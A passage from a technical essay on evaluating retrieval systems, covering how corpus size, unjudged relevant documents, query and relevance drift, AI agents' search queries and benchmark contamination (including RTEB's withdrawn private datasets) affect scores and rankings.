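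The overall rankings are much more stable, with correlations of 0.975 and 0.983 with the two official versions. Those versions already use some shrunken corpora, so the comparison partly shows that shrinking a corpus twice gives much the same ranking as shrinking it once. The comparison with BEIR's full corpora is more informative, and the rankings stayed similar there too. However, Tateno tested mainly open models with up to about a billion parameters and no commercial ones, so these correlations can't show whether a commercial model would lose its lead on large corpora, as Voyage-4-large did on FormBench.

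Fröbe and colleagues propose shrinking a corpus to the first 100 to 1,000 results from every system that contributed to the original labels. Because different systems make different mistakes, the sample contains many kinds of plausible wrong answer. The recommended version reduces ClueWeb09 from 4 terabytes to 0.9 gigabytes. To check whether the smaller corpus would be fair to a new system, they repeatedly left out one team's systems, along with any documents that only that team had found, and then scored those systems. They found the results reliable when the sample included between 100 and 1,000 results per system.

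A sample taken only from BM25's results would be less fair. Every document in it shares at least one word with a query, so it leaves out relevant documents that only a dense retriever could find.

### When good results count as wrong

A score can fall as a corpus grows even if the results are just as good. Suppose two pages answer the OSAP query equally well, but only one has a relevance label. A perfect retriever would score both pages equally, so the labelled page is equally likely to rank first or second, and the average reciprocal rank is 0.75. If a larger corpus has ten equally good pages and still only one label, the average falls to 0.29.

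MS MARCO is especially prone to this problem. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and Yan (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, point out that 94% of its nearly 7,000 development queries have only one passage labelled relevant, and none has more than four. Many of the passages that good retrievers ranked first seemed to them better than the labelled one. A retriever that ranks the better passage first and the labelled one second gets half the credit of one that does the reverse.

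To see how much this mattered, they collected the top passage from leading entries on the MS MARCO leaderboard for over 500 queries. Crowd workers chose the better passage from each pair, and the researchers rescored the entries using these preferences. The results supported their concern that scores based on the official labels might no longer reflect real improvements. The problem gets worse as retrievers improve, because stronger retrievers more often find passages better than the labelled one.

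Missing labels also complicate Reimers and Gurevych's results with real MS MARCO passages. The 8.8 million added passages included many unlabelled answers as well as wrong ones. The results with random strings prove that some of the decline was real, but not how much.

### Labels collected from older systems

Pooling can put new kinds of retriever at a disadvantage. If every system contributing to a pool retrieves passages by matching words, judges will seldom see a relevant passage that shares no words with the query. A later dense retriever may find such a passage and get no credit for it.

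Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) gives an example from TREC-COVID, taken from the BEIR paper. Nobody had judged 22.4% of the documents that ANCE, an early dense retriever, placed in its top ten. Once people had judged them, ANCE's nDCG@10 rose from 0.652 to 0.735. Much smaller differences decide many leaderboard comparisons.

*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) checked 25 retrieval systems for the same problem, using language models that debate whether a document is relevant. On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were relevant but unlabelled. The share was higher for several recent retrievers and for systems that rewrote queries or reranked results. If the models' judgements are reliable enough, the old labels understate the newer systems' lead.

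The penalty varies widely by dataset. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, researchers at JPMorganChase took pools judged by a language model and, for each of six families of retrievers in turn, left out the documents that only that family had found. The affected retrievers lost up to 0.055 in nDCG@10 on TREC-COVID, where ten pairs of retrievers swapped ranks, and up to 0.033 on FiQA, where eight did. On Natural Questions, the largest loss was 0.008 and no pairs swapped. Restoring the missing judgements corrected all these errors, as expected, because the fully judged ranking appears to have been the standard of comparison.

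Other recent benchmarks show that labels can be incomplete without much effect on rankings. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) found more relevant documents by pooling results from several systems. The average number per query rose from 11.7 to 16.6 on a task with Twitter posts, but only from 10.7 to 11.3 on one with mathematics problems. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory protocols, recovered relevant passages from a set of near misses. Including these passages changed average nDCG@10 only slightly and left the order of the retrievers much the same.

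Older collections with thorough labels can still test modern retrievers fairly. The TREC news collection used in the GenTREC experiment has about half a million documents and 311,410 judgements. Judges have seen 59% of its documents for at least one query. ClueWeb09 has 84,366 judgements for a billion pages, and judges have seen fewer than 1% of those pages.

In 2021, TREC's deep learning track moved to a new version of MS MARCO with 138 million passages, up from 8.8 million. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, the queries had so many relevant results that the organisers ran out of resources to judge them. Too many good results were left unjudged for the 2021 data to be used to score new systems reliably. The next year, the organisers stopped judging whole documents separately and used all their judging resources on passages.

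Missing labels don't always fully explain why BM25 beats dense retrievers. On Touché, BM25 kept part of its lead even after researchers filled in the missing labels.

### Telling the two effects apart

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test case because it enlarges a corpus without judging any of the new documents. It has 830 difficult research questions and 100,195 documents. People verified the documents that support each answer, and most of the others are pages that Google returned for simpler parts of the questions. The researchers then added pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. The paper describes the enlarged corpus as roughly ten times larger, but by its own counts it is nearly a hundred times larger.

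| Retriever | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, enlarged | Recall@1000, original | Recall@1000, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 20.3 | 16.4 | 76.7 | 64.2 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 16.8 | 11.8 | 73.9 | 56.3 |

The dense retrievers' scores could only stay the same or fall. A document's similarity to a query doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus, so the original documents kept their relative order, and every new document ranked among them counted as irrelevant. BM25 could improve because adding documents changes its idf weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that the additional text gave it a better estimate of which words are rare.

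The ranking of the three retrievers did not change, and Chen and colleagues conclude that 100,000 documents are enough for valid comparisons. But the original gaps were wide, at 3.5 and 15.2 points of nDCG@10, so the test provides little evidence about retrievers with closer scores.

The retrieval scores alone can't show whether the new pages were worse. Answer accuracy provides some evidence, because marking an answer right or wrong doesn't require a label for each page. When the language model Qwen3-32B searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, its accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% on the enlarged corpus. With the same retriever, the Search-R1 model fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Both models improved with BM25. The declines suggest that at least some of the new pages displaced better evidence. However, they amount to only 27 and 17 questions out of 830, and a weak language model may fail to use a good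 page it receives.

A team can answer the question directly by judging the new results. It runs the same queries on both corpora, collects the unjudged documents from the top ten on the larger one, and has people judge them without knowing which retriever found them. It then recalculates the score.

Suppose that six of the first ten results are relevant on the small corpus, so precision is 0.6. On the large corpus, the top ten contains two of the labelled documents and eight unjudged ones, and measured precision falls to 0.2. If judges find that five of the eight are relevant, true precision is 0.7 and the results have improved. If only one is relevant, true precision is 0.3. In that case, missing labels account for 0.1 of the apparent drop of 0.4, and the other 0.3 is a real loss.

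Precision is a better measure than recall for this purpose. Recall is the share of known relevant documents that a retriever returns, so finding more relevant documents can lower it even if the retriever's results stay the same. The denominator of nDCG can grow for the same reason. Comparing two retrievers also requires judging the results of both, because new labels for only one would replace the old bias with a new one. For 300 queries, this takes at most 6,000 judgements, and fewer if the two retrievers' results overlap.

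A team that can't get the remaining documents judged can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. In the example, precision is 0.2 if all eight unjudged documents are irrelevant and 1.0 if all are relevant. If the ranges for two retrievers overlap, the existing labels may not be enough to choose between them.

A real loss may still have more than one cause. If the original documents are clean Wikipedia articles and the added ones come from a web crawl, noise and corpus size will both affect the result. To measure the effect of size alone, a team needs to add documents from the same source and process them with the same extraction software.

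### Public collections at web scale

Public benchmarks can be large. ClueWeb22 has ten billion documents, according to Fröbe and colleagues, compared with 14.9 million in BEIR's largest corpus. But few researchers have the computing power to use all of it. Fröbe and colleagues cite an estimate that indexing half of ClueWeb09 with an efficient neural model takes 71 days on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017. At that rate, ten billion documents would take nearly four years. Newer hardware is much faster, and a large company can divide the work among thousands of processors, but a university group comparing twenty embedding models would have to index the corpus again for each one.

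Labels are harder to scale than documents. Microsoft's MS MARCO Web Search, released in 2024, combines ClueWeb22 with real Bing queries and uses clicks as relevance labels. This provides millions of labels without paid judges. But people can click only on pages that a search engine shows them, so the labeled pages come largely from Bing's own results. A new retriever gets no credit for finding a relevant page that Bing never displayed.

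## Distribution shift in queries, documents and relevance

A relevance label can be right when a judge records it and wrong a year later. In early 2025, a page about Francis was a good result for the query "who is the pope". He died on 21 April, the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May, and a page that calls Francis the current pope is now a bad result. A retriever evaluated on a test collection from 2024 would still get full credit for ranking that page first.

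### Queries, documents and right answers

The pope example is a relevance shift, in which the query stays the same but a different document now answers it. Query shift is a change in what people ask or how often they ask it, such as when OSAP queries multiply in late summer because students are applying. Corpus shift is a change in the documents, for example if Ontario splits its student aid page into four or deletes an old guide.

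Queries, documents and relevance often shift together. In May 2025, many more people searched for news of the conclave, news sites published a flood of articles about it, and the correct answer to "who is the pope" changed. But relevance can also shift when the corpus doesn't. People who typed "olympics" in July 2024 mostly wanted pages about the Paris Games, and in February 2026 they mostly wanted pages about the Milan and Cortina Games, though pages about both had existed for years.

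A benchmark can also differ from real traffic on the day a service launches, before anything has had time to change. Scale AI's customer, whose users asked queries unlike the curated test set, had this kind of mismatch. Drift is the change that comes after launch. For query shift, the two simply add up. Let v be a group's share of the benchmark, w₀ its share of traffic at launch, w₁ its share a year later, and s the retriever's score on the group:

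bias after a year = Σ (v − w₀) × s + Σ (w₀ − w₁) × s

System A in the earlier example scores 0.5 higher on common queries than on rare ones. Suppose common queries make up 90% of the benchmark, 60% of traffic at launch and 40% a year later. The mismatch at launch contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the bias, and drift over the following year contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A better sample of users' queries at launch would have removed the 0.15. Removing the 0.10 requires a new sample, and drift alarms are meant to alert the team when it needs one. Corpus and relevance shift are harder to put in a formula because they change s itself.

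A query log can have a long tail without shifting over time. A support bot could receive 60% new strings every day for ten years while its users' problems stayed the same. A random sample of queries from the first year would then still give the right average score in the tenth. To separate the long tail from shift, a team can split one month's log into random halves and measure the share of queries in one half that are missing from the other. If that share is 60%, and comparing equally large samples from June and December gives 70%, only the extra ten percentage points come from change over time.

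### The same questions a year later

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied corpus shift by keeping the questions fixed as the documents changed. They took 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They then collected snapshots of ten related software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025, and split the files into chunks. Over that year, LangChain's main repository shrank from 11,037 chunks to 3,628 as its developers reorganised it and removed documentation.

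A language model then judged which chunks supported the 640 key facts in the original answers. All but one still had support in 2025, though often in a different place. LangChain's main repository supplied 50.9% of the relevant chunks in 2024 and 24.8% in 2025. For a question about an error in loading PDF files, nearly all of the 12 relevant chunks came from LangChain in 2024. In 2025 there were 26 relevant chunks from six repositories, and LlamaIndex, a competing project, supplied the most.

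Most of the 14 retrievers scored slightly lower on the newer corpus. On a version of nDCG@10 that gives less credit for repeating the same fact, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 0.503 to 0.480 and BM25 from 0.228 to 0.187. Kendall's τ between the retriever rankings on the two corpora was 0.846 on that measure, so about 92% of retriever pairs kept their order. τ was 0.978 for Recall@50 and 0.692 for the share of key facts covered by the first 20 results.

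These are good results for a benchmark whose makers judge the documents again every year, but few do. If someone reused the 2024 labels on the 2025 corpus, half of the labels for relevant chunks would come from a repository that had since lost two-thirds of its chunks. The study also could not detect a relevance shift like the one in the pope example, because the key facts came from the original answers. If the correct fix for an import error changed in 2025, a chunk that described the old fix would still count as relevant. The study left out any new questions that programmers began to ask that year.

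### LongEval's monthly snapshots

LongEval, a competition at the European evaluation forum CLEF, tests retrieval systems on queries, documents and labels that all change over time. For its web task, the French search engine Qwant supplied monthly snapshots of documents and user queries from June 2022 to August 2023. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* reports 19 million documents and 119,341 queries in the training data, which run to February 2023, and 14 million documents and 63,416 queries in the test data, which run from March to August. The paper gives the test period as seven months but lists six snapshots. Each team had to train its system only on the earlier data and run it unchanged on every test month.

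*DS@GT at LongEval* (Miyaguchi, Afrulbasha and Pramov, 2025) explains how the labels are calculated from clicks. The calculation assumes that people read a results page from the top down, so it counts only the times a document appeared at or above a clicked result. If a document appeared there 40 times and people clicked it 10 times, its estimated attractiveness is 10/40, or 0.25. The organisers convert this number into a grade of 0, 1 or 2. The method reduces the advantage of high-ranked documents but can't remove every bias in click labels.

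LongEval's choice of queries probably makes it a mild test of query shift. According to Miyaguchi and colleagues, the organisers first chose 28 topics, including water, cars, taxes, Eurovision and Johnny Depp, using tools such as Google Trends to check that they were popular and stayed popular. They then took the Qwant queries that contained a topic's name, kept the most frequent ones, and dropped any with fewer than ten relevance assessments. Subjects that nobody searched for until June 2023 and queries that only three people typed therefore had little chance of being included.

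The documents could change more. The further apart two months are, the fewer documents they share. Miyaguchi and colleagues grouped the words in samples of documents into topics and found a separate topic for French elections in June 2022 and one for fuel prices in October.

Scores barely changed from March to May 2023, and almost half of the systems improved. But between March and August, the median system lost about 17% of its nDCG@10, among the 42 for which the organisers report changes. One very weak dense retriever improved from 0.034 to 0.073, and the rest lost between 5% and 34%. The table shows BM25 and four of the better systems.

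| System | March | May | August | Loss, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON (run 1) | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 33% |
| Boosting by past clicks | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 29% |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 22% |
| 3DS2A (with reranking) | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.337 | 16% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 10% |

Rankings changed much less than scores. Kendall's τ between the March and August rankings was 0.893, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. RACOON's system fell from first in March to third in August, but a team that had chosen it in March would have lost little, since it trailed RISE by only 0.013 in August.

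Most of the heaviest losses were in systems that reuse old labels. One such baseline, boosting by past clicks, moves a document up if people clicked it for the same query in an earlier month. This works very well as long as the same pages exist and people still want them, and it was still the second-best method in August.

### Harder queries or worse systems

None of these systems changed between March and August. A system that lost 22% may have scored lower because the August test was harder for every system, or because it depended on something that had gone out of date. Retraining or refreshing it would help only in the second case.

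LongEval's other 2025 task, a search of scientific papers, shows how much scores can depend on the test set. One team's BM25 system scored 0.102 on queries from November and December 2024 and 0.292 on a set dominated by new queries from January 2025. The first set had only 99 queries, but assuming a typical standard deviation of 0.3, the random error would be about 0.03, far too small to explain the difference. The two sets of queries, documents and clicks must have differed in difficulty. Rankings were also less stable, with a τ of 0.500, meaning that about a quarter of pairs changed places.

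To correct for this, the organisers compare every system with BM25 on the same month's data. BM25 has little that can go out of date, because it isn't trained on old clicks and can recompute its word weights from each new corpus. Its 10% loss is therefore a rough measure of how much harder August was.

Boosting by past clicks led BM25 by 0.247 in March but by only 0.120 in August. If both systems' scores had fallen by 10%, the lead would still have been about 0.222. The organisers measure the change in two ways. Delta relative improvement is how far the lead, as a share of BM25's score, fell between the two months, here from 88% to 47%. The effect ratio is the later lead divided by the earlier one, which is about a half here and would be 1 for a system that kept its whole advantage.

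The correction also reduces apparent gains. Almost half of the systems scored higher in May than in March, but BM25's score rose too, so only three improved relative to BM25.

The organisers also tried standardising scores, which compares a system with all the other participants on each query. By this measure, boosting by past clicks was the best system in August, and they suggest that using historical data helps keep it stable. The comparison with BM25 is evidence against this. Many of the participants also reused old clicks, and standardised scores can't reveal a decline that most participants share.

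Correcting scores against BM25 assumes that whatever made August harder affected BM25 and the other systems equally. If people had begun to word their queries less like the pages they wanted, BM25's scores would have fallen more than a dense retriever's, and the correction would have made the dense retriever appear to improve when it had not. The measured change also depends on the starting month. In LongEval's 2023 edition, systems improved over time on average, and in 2024 they declined.

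### The 2026 edition

LongEval's fourth edition, in 2026, moved from web to scholarly search, according to CLEF's *LongEval* page. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) report the official nDCG@10 scores for their own systems and two baselines over three periods of 2025.

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Loss |
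|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on full text, with dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 37% |
| BM25 on full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 45% |
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B on titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45% |

The losses are much larger than on the web data, but the order of these four systems never changes. The embedding model and BM25 also lose nearly the same share of their scores. Because the two methods are so different, their similar losses probably mean that most of the decline comes from a harder test in the autumn.

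Adding dates seems to help. Wu and Yang's method predicts whether a query is about a current or an established topic, then ranks recent papers higher for current topics and older papers higher for established ones. Its lead over plain BM25 on titles and abstracts grew from 0.015 to 0.040. But on development data, their local version of the same idea reduced the full-text BM25 score from 0.330 to 0.009. They attribute this drop to badly calibrated weights, and they report no significance tests for the official gain.

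Wu and Yang found that every relevant paper with a known date for the 100 training queries had appeared before March 2025. Papers that arrived in the next three months could only make those queries harder, as added passages did in the corpus-size experiments.

### Queries written by AI agents

The service itself can also cause drift. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says people using its AI features are "able to ask questions they could never ask before". A larger change may come from AI agents. Given one question from a person, an agent may send a search engine five queries, read the results, and send five more.

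There is no good public figure for the share of search traffic that comes from AI agents. The headline of Martechvibe's *88% of Search Traffic is Now Driven by AI Agents* misstates its source. BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, reported in 2026 that agent requests had reached 88% of the level of human search activity. If the two are comparable, agents account for 88 out of every 188 requests, or 47%. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports findings from the security company Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion internet interactions in 2025. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled that year, but agents were still a tiny percentage of the total. That analysis covers all kinds of web traffic, so it doesn't show agents' share of searches either.

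#### The DeepResearchGym logs

The largest public record of agents' queries comes from DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on AI agents. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests from June to December 2025, grouped into 3.97 million sessions. A language model classified the purpose of a sample of sessions with two to ten queries each. About 89% of these sessions looked for facts. Their queries averaged 7.6 words, compared with 10.6 in sessions looking for instructions and 12.7 in those with questions that take reasoning.

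When agents moved from one query to the next, 32% of the new queries were the same as the previous one or nearly so, and these repeats retrieved mostly the same documents. In fact-seeking sessions, the share of repeats rose to 43% by the ninth step.

The log also has a long tail, in which 38.38% of distinct queries occur only once. Another 15.5% occur two or three times, and the remaining 46% occur at least four times. Every 100 distinct queries therefore account for at least 38 + 2 × 16 + 4 × 46 = 254 requests, so singletons make up no more than 15% of traffic. By that measure, the traffic is much more repetitive than the support bot's in the earlier example, where 60% of queries were singletons.

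Some of that repetition may come from how researchers use the service. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, and a team that trains or tests an agent will run the same questions many times. To check for this, Ning and colleagues compared a million logged queries with four benchmarks for agents and found that fewer than 0.4% were similar to a benchmark question. They also note that the requests came from 25 countries and that two randomly chosen queries usually have little in common. But the four benchmarks did not include HotpotQA, a common source of training questions for search agents. Two of their published example queries are about the headquarters and parent company of Oberoi Hotels, and a HotpotQA question is about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The logs are good evidence of how agents search in research settings,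 but weaker evidence of what a commercial search engine receives.

Agents' queries also depend on the retriever. Suppose an agent has two equally important questions. The retriever answers one on the first attempt but fails on the other, which the agent rewords five times without success. Only one of the seven logged queries succeeded, so a test set drawn from the log would score the retriever at 0.14, even though it answered half of the questions. With a better retriever, the agent would not have sent the five retries. How often this happens is unknown, because the logs don't record whether an agent found what it wanted.

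Query wording may also depend on the retriever. When an agent changed its query, an average of 54% of the new words had already appeared in text the service had returned. Ning and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the agent took the words from there, since it could have produced them anyway.

#### The Agentic Search Queryset

*A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) took a more controlled approach, giving agents questions from three existing datasets (HotpotQA, MS MARCO and the open-ended Researchy Questions) and recording every search. The resulting Agentic Search Queryset lets researchers compare a person's question with the queries an agent derived from it.

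A Mac spellchecker found errors in about 16% of the human queries and 5% of the agents' queries. On Researchy Questions, people repeated an exact query within a session 12% of the time and agents 5%. The DeepResearchGym figure of 32% also counts rewordings, so it doesn't conflict with these results. Question words such as "what" and "how" were 25–50% less frequent in the agents' queries. On MS MARCO, the most active agent's queries averaged 6.2 words, almost the same as the original 6.4. On HotpotQA, the same agent broke questions of about 16 words into queries of eight or nine words.

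The agents were all small, with three or seven billion parameters, and sometimes behaved oddly. One three-billion-parameter agent made only about 300 searches for 7,405 HotpotQA questions because it nearly always answered from memory. Another run went on for 186 searches. Larger commercial agents may search quite differently. Every session also began with a benchmark question, so the dataset can show how agents transform queries but not what people ask agents to do. Pezzuti and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't be used to study query frequency or the long tail.

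#### What agents change for benchmarks

The difference in spelling between human and agent queries probably matters little for a good retriever. If a typo lowers a query's score by 10%, which is within the range given earlier for general-purpose embedding models, then typos in 16% of human queries lower the average score by 1.6%, and typos in 5% of agent queries lower it by 0.5%. Moving from human to agent traffic would therefore raise the score by about 1%. The gain would be nearer 5% for Contriever, which is much more sensitive to typos. In spelling and length, benchmarks made of tidy questions may be closer to agents' queries than to people's.

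The greater problem is that a benchmark like BEIR scores each query separately. An agent can recover from a poor first result by searching again, which takes more time and money, or it can follow a misleading page and spend the rest of the session on the wrong subject. Neither outcome affects an average of nDCG@10 over independent queries.

Some evidence suggests that retrievers trained on human questions are not ideal for agents. *Agentic-R* (2026) presents a retriever trained for agents' searches. With it, an agent's answers exactly matched the reference answers about 3.2 percentage points more often than with the next-best retriever, and two other agents gained about two points. Earlier retrievers trained to find passages for language models answering users' questions did not consistently beat general-purpose ones. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Agents' queries differ from users'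 questions, and a passage that helps answer a question in one step may be less useful in a search with several. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

Nobody has yet shown that the best retriever for human queries is the wrong choice for agents' queries. To test this, researchers would need relevance labels for a sample of agents' queries, so that they could rank the same retrievers on those queries and on the original questions that prompted them. The Agentic Search Queryset already pairs agents' queries with the original questions, but only the questions have labels.

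## Training on public test sets and the use of private ones

Suppose a retriever averages 0.60 on a public benchmark but only 0.50 on a service with the same kinds of queries and documents in the same proportions. Rare queries, messy pages and drift can't explain the difference. The 0.60 may have been too high because the retriever's makers trained it on the benchmark or used the benchmark to choose it. In the reweighting formula, s is then higher than r, so the average is wrong even when every share matches.

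### How training and selection raise a score

The simplest form of contamination is having test items in the training data. Training an embedding model moves the vectors of a query and its relevant document closer together. If the OSAP query and its labelled passage are among the training pairs, the passage will probably rank first when the test repeats the query, but the permanent resident who asks about OSAP in her own words may get no better results than before.

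Training on a benchmark's own training split is more respectable than training on its test set. Many datasets include separate training queries, collected and labelled in the same way as the test queries. A retriever trained on them learns what relevant passages look like in that dataset without seeing the test answers. The gain can be large and real, as it was when DPR was trained on birthplace questions, but it is little evidence of how the retriever would do on anything else. In a discussion of how MTEB should label such models, the maintainer Kenneth Enevoldsen (2025) called the result of training on the training set "inflated performance".

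A team can also raise its score without training on the benchmark, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each one's score on a dataset has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 0.019 too high on average. Averaging over 15 datasets cuts the standard deviation to 0.0026 and the excess to about 0.005. That is far too small to explain a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes MTEB's leaderboard as having more than 400 models with marginal differences between them.

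Even with averaging, a team that keeps whichever version scores higher on a benchmark full of common queries will end up with a retriever suited to those queries. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul objects mainly to the secrecy of this process, in which a developer tries many changes in private and discloses only the ones that worked.

### Overlap between training data and BEIR

BEIR is no longer a reliable zero-shot test because developers now routinely train on its datasets, according to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*.

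*Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) gives examples of overlap between training data and BEIR. GTE's training data includes duplicate questions from Stack Exchange, and finding such duplicates is the task in CQADupStack, a BEIR dataset. Its pre-training data includes paper abstracts, tweets and news, which BEIR also uses. Less directly, training on the fact-checking set FEVER can also prepare a model for the similar Climate-FEVER, as can matching scientific papers to their titles for SciDocs. The paper's own model, trained only on general web text with synthetic queries, typically scored below GTE, BGE and Arctic on datasets like these. This is consistent with overlap helping, though the models also differ in other ways.

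MTEB gives each model a "zero-shot score" based on which of the benchmark's datasets the model's developers say they trained on. The score depends on the developers' honesty and record-keeping, and according to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), it typically covers only training splits.

### RTEB's open and private datasets

RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, launched in beta on 1 October 2025 to test models on data their developers couldn't access. The launch post lists 20 open datasets, which anyone can download, and 13 private ones, which only MTEB's maintainers can test models on. For the private sets, the maintainers publish a description, some statistics and a few sample queries with their documents. Most of the data concerns law, finance, healthcare or programming, and the main measure is nDCG@10.

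Hugging Face suggested treating a significantly lower score on the private datasets than on the open ones as a sign of overfitting, and reported that some models already scored notably lower. The table below gives some later results published by Octen, which makes embedding models and whose largest model led the leaderboard on 12 January 2026.

| Model | Open average | Private average | Difference |
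|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.795 | 0.816 | +0.020 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.743 | 0.828 | +0.084 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.731 | 0.784 | +0.053 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.722 | 0.808 | +0.086 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 0.653 | 0.794 | +0.141 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.581 | 0.669 | +0.089 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.509 | 0.709 | +0.200 |

All 18 models for which Octen gives both public and private averages score higher on the private datasets, by 0.10 on average. The most likely reason is that the private datasets are easier. Several of them, including those of Japanese laws, French tax cases and German dialogues, use a document's own title or summary as the query.

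Octen cites the small difference between its open and private scores as proof that its models don't overfit. But if a typical model scores 0.10 higher on the private sets, a gain of only 0.02 means that Octen's open score is unusually high relative to its private score. By RTEB's reasoning, that is closer to a warning sign. The small gain may also be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 0.795 has less room to improve.

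The two rankings of the 18 models are similar, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.83, but the top model changes. Octen's model leads voyage-3-large by 0.052 on the open datasets and trails it by 0.012 on the private ones.

Some of RTEB's private datasets also draw on public data, so "private" is a somewhat loose description. According to the launch post, one private finance dataset comes from TAT-QA, a public set of questions about tables and text, and another combines new pairs with existing public data, including BEIR's FiQA. The Japanese programming set is a subset of the public CoNaLa challenge. A developer who trained on those sources could have included some of the test material without access to RTEB's private files.

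### Why the Private column disappeared

MTEB's maintainers have since removed the private results from the leaderboard. The code change refers to GitHub issue 3902, where Octen had complained that some participants had access to the private datasets and could gain an advantage even unintentionally. According to Octen, core members of MTEB acknowledged the structural problem, and people in the discussion proposed an oversight committee drawn from several parties.

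At the launch, the maintainers had promised not to publish models trained on the private data and to test on it only through public channels. However, one of the launch post's authors lists Voyage AI, which sells embedding models, among his organisations on Hugging Face. This is a possible conflict of interest, but not evidence of misuse. The averages show no sign of misuse either, since Voyage-3-large gains 0.084 on the private datasets, almost exactly as much as Google's gemini-embedding-001, which has a similar open score. Octen also had an interest in the outcome, because its best model trailed on the private datasets.

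The code change hides the Private column, leaves private tasks out of the ranking, and replaces the overall average with the average over open datasets. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still has a notice that the removal is temporary, with a link to an announcement. The page also still has instructions for developers on how to submit results on private tasks. For now, the leaderboard doesn't show the comparison RTEB was designed to provide.

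A company with its own queries and documents can run a private test. When a reader recommended this at the launch, RTEB co-author Tom Aarsen agreed it was the best option but said "not everyone has that data ready", according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models*.

### FreshStack's recent documents

Another way to limit contamination is to keep the benchmark public but build it from recent material on subjects that few training sets cover. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with Stack Overflow questions on five programming topics, such as LangChain and the game engine Godot. Its corpus consists of code and documentation from GitHub, cut into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens.

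GPT-4o extracts the key facts from the original answers and judges which chunks support them. BM25 and three embedding models supply the candidate chunks. Kuissi and colleagues also used a language model for this judgment in their later LangChain study.

The best single retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, averaged 0.365 on the version of nDCG@10 that gives less credit for repeated facts, and BM25 averaged 0.218. Merging the four retrievers' results gave 0.343. Searching with the key facts instead of the question raised the merged system's score to 0.541. The corpus therefore contains considerably better results than the retrievers find from the questions alone.

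These low scores don't show that scores on older benchmarks were inflated, because FreshStack's long, technical questions could be hard for a retriever whether or not it had trained on BEIR. FreshStack is also one of RTEB's open datasets, and Thakur and colleagues expect it to suffer from contamination and overfitting too. Among the language models that write answers from the search results, GPT-4.1 already fully covered 60.0% of the key facts with no documents, about the same as GPT-4o with search (60.1%). Thakur and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4.1's more recent training data.

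### Whether contamination changes rankings

If every model's score is inflated by the same amount, a team can still use the leaderboard to choose one. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found something close to this for 47 public language models. They compared the models' accuracy on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), with their accuracy on paraphrases of the same questions, because a model that had memorised a question should do better on the original wording.

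The rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The ranking on newly written questions of the same kind still correlated with the original at 0.972. The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also examined small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. In the strongest case, the model fell 17 places on GSM8K when paraphrases replaced the originals.

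The study supports its claim about rankings better than its claim about scores. Its measure compares models with each other, so it can't detect contamination that all of them share. The evidence that scores are inflated comes from earlier work and from the deliberately contaminated models. The 47 public models also date from the era of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to retrievers. Much of the test material in language models' training data gets there by accident, through web crawls that resemble each other. Makers of embedding models choose their training datasets and make different choices, and BM25 isn't trained at all, so the inflation is less likely to be equal. Where hundreds of models nearly tie, even a small difference in inflation is enough to reorder them. Xiao and Cheng's method also treats training on a benchmark's own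 training split as legitimate, and the two models trained that way showed no sign of contamination (−0.012). For retrievers, that split may be the main source of inflated scores.

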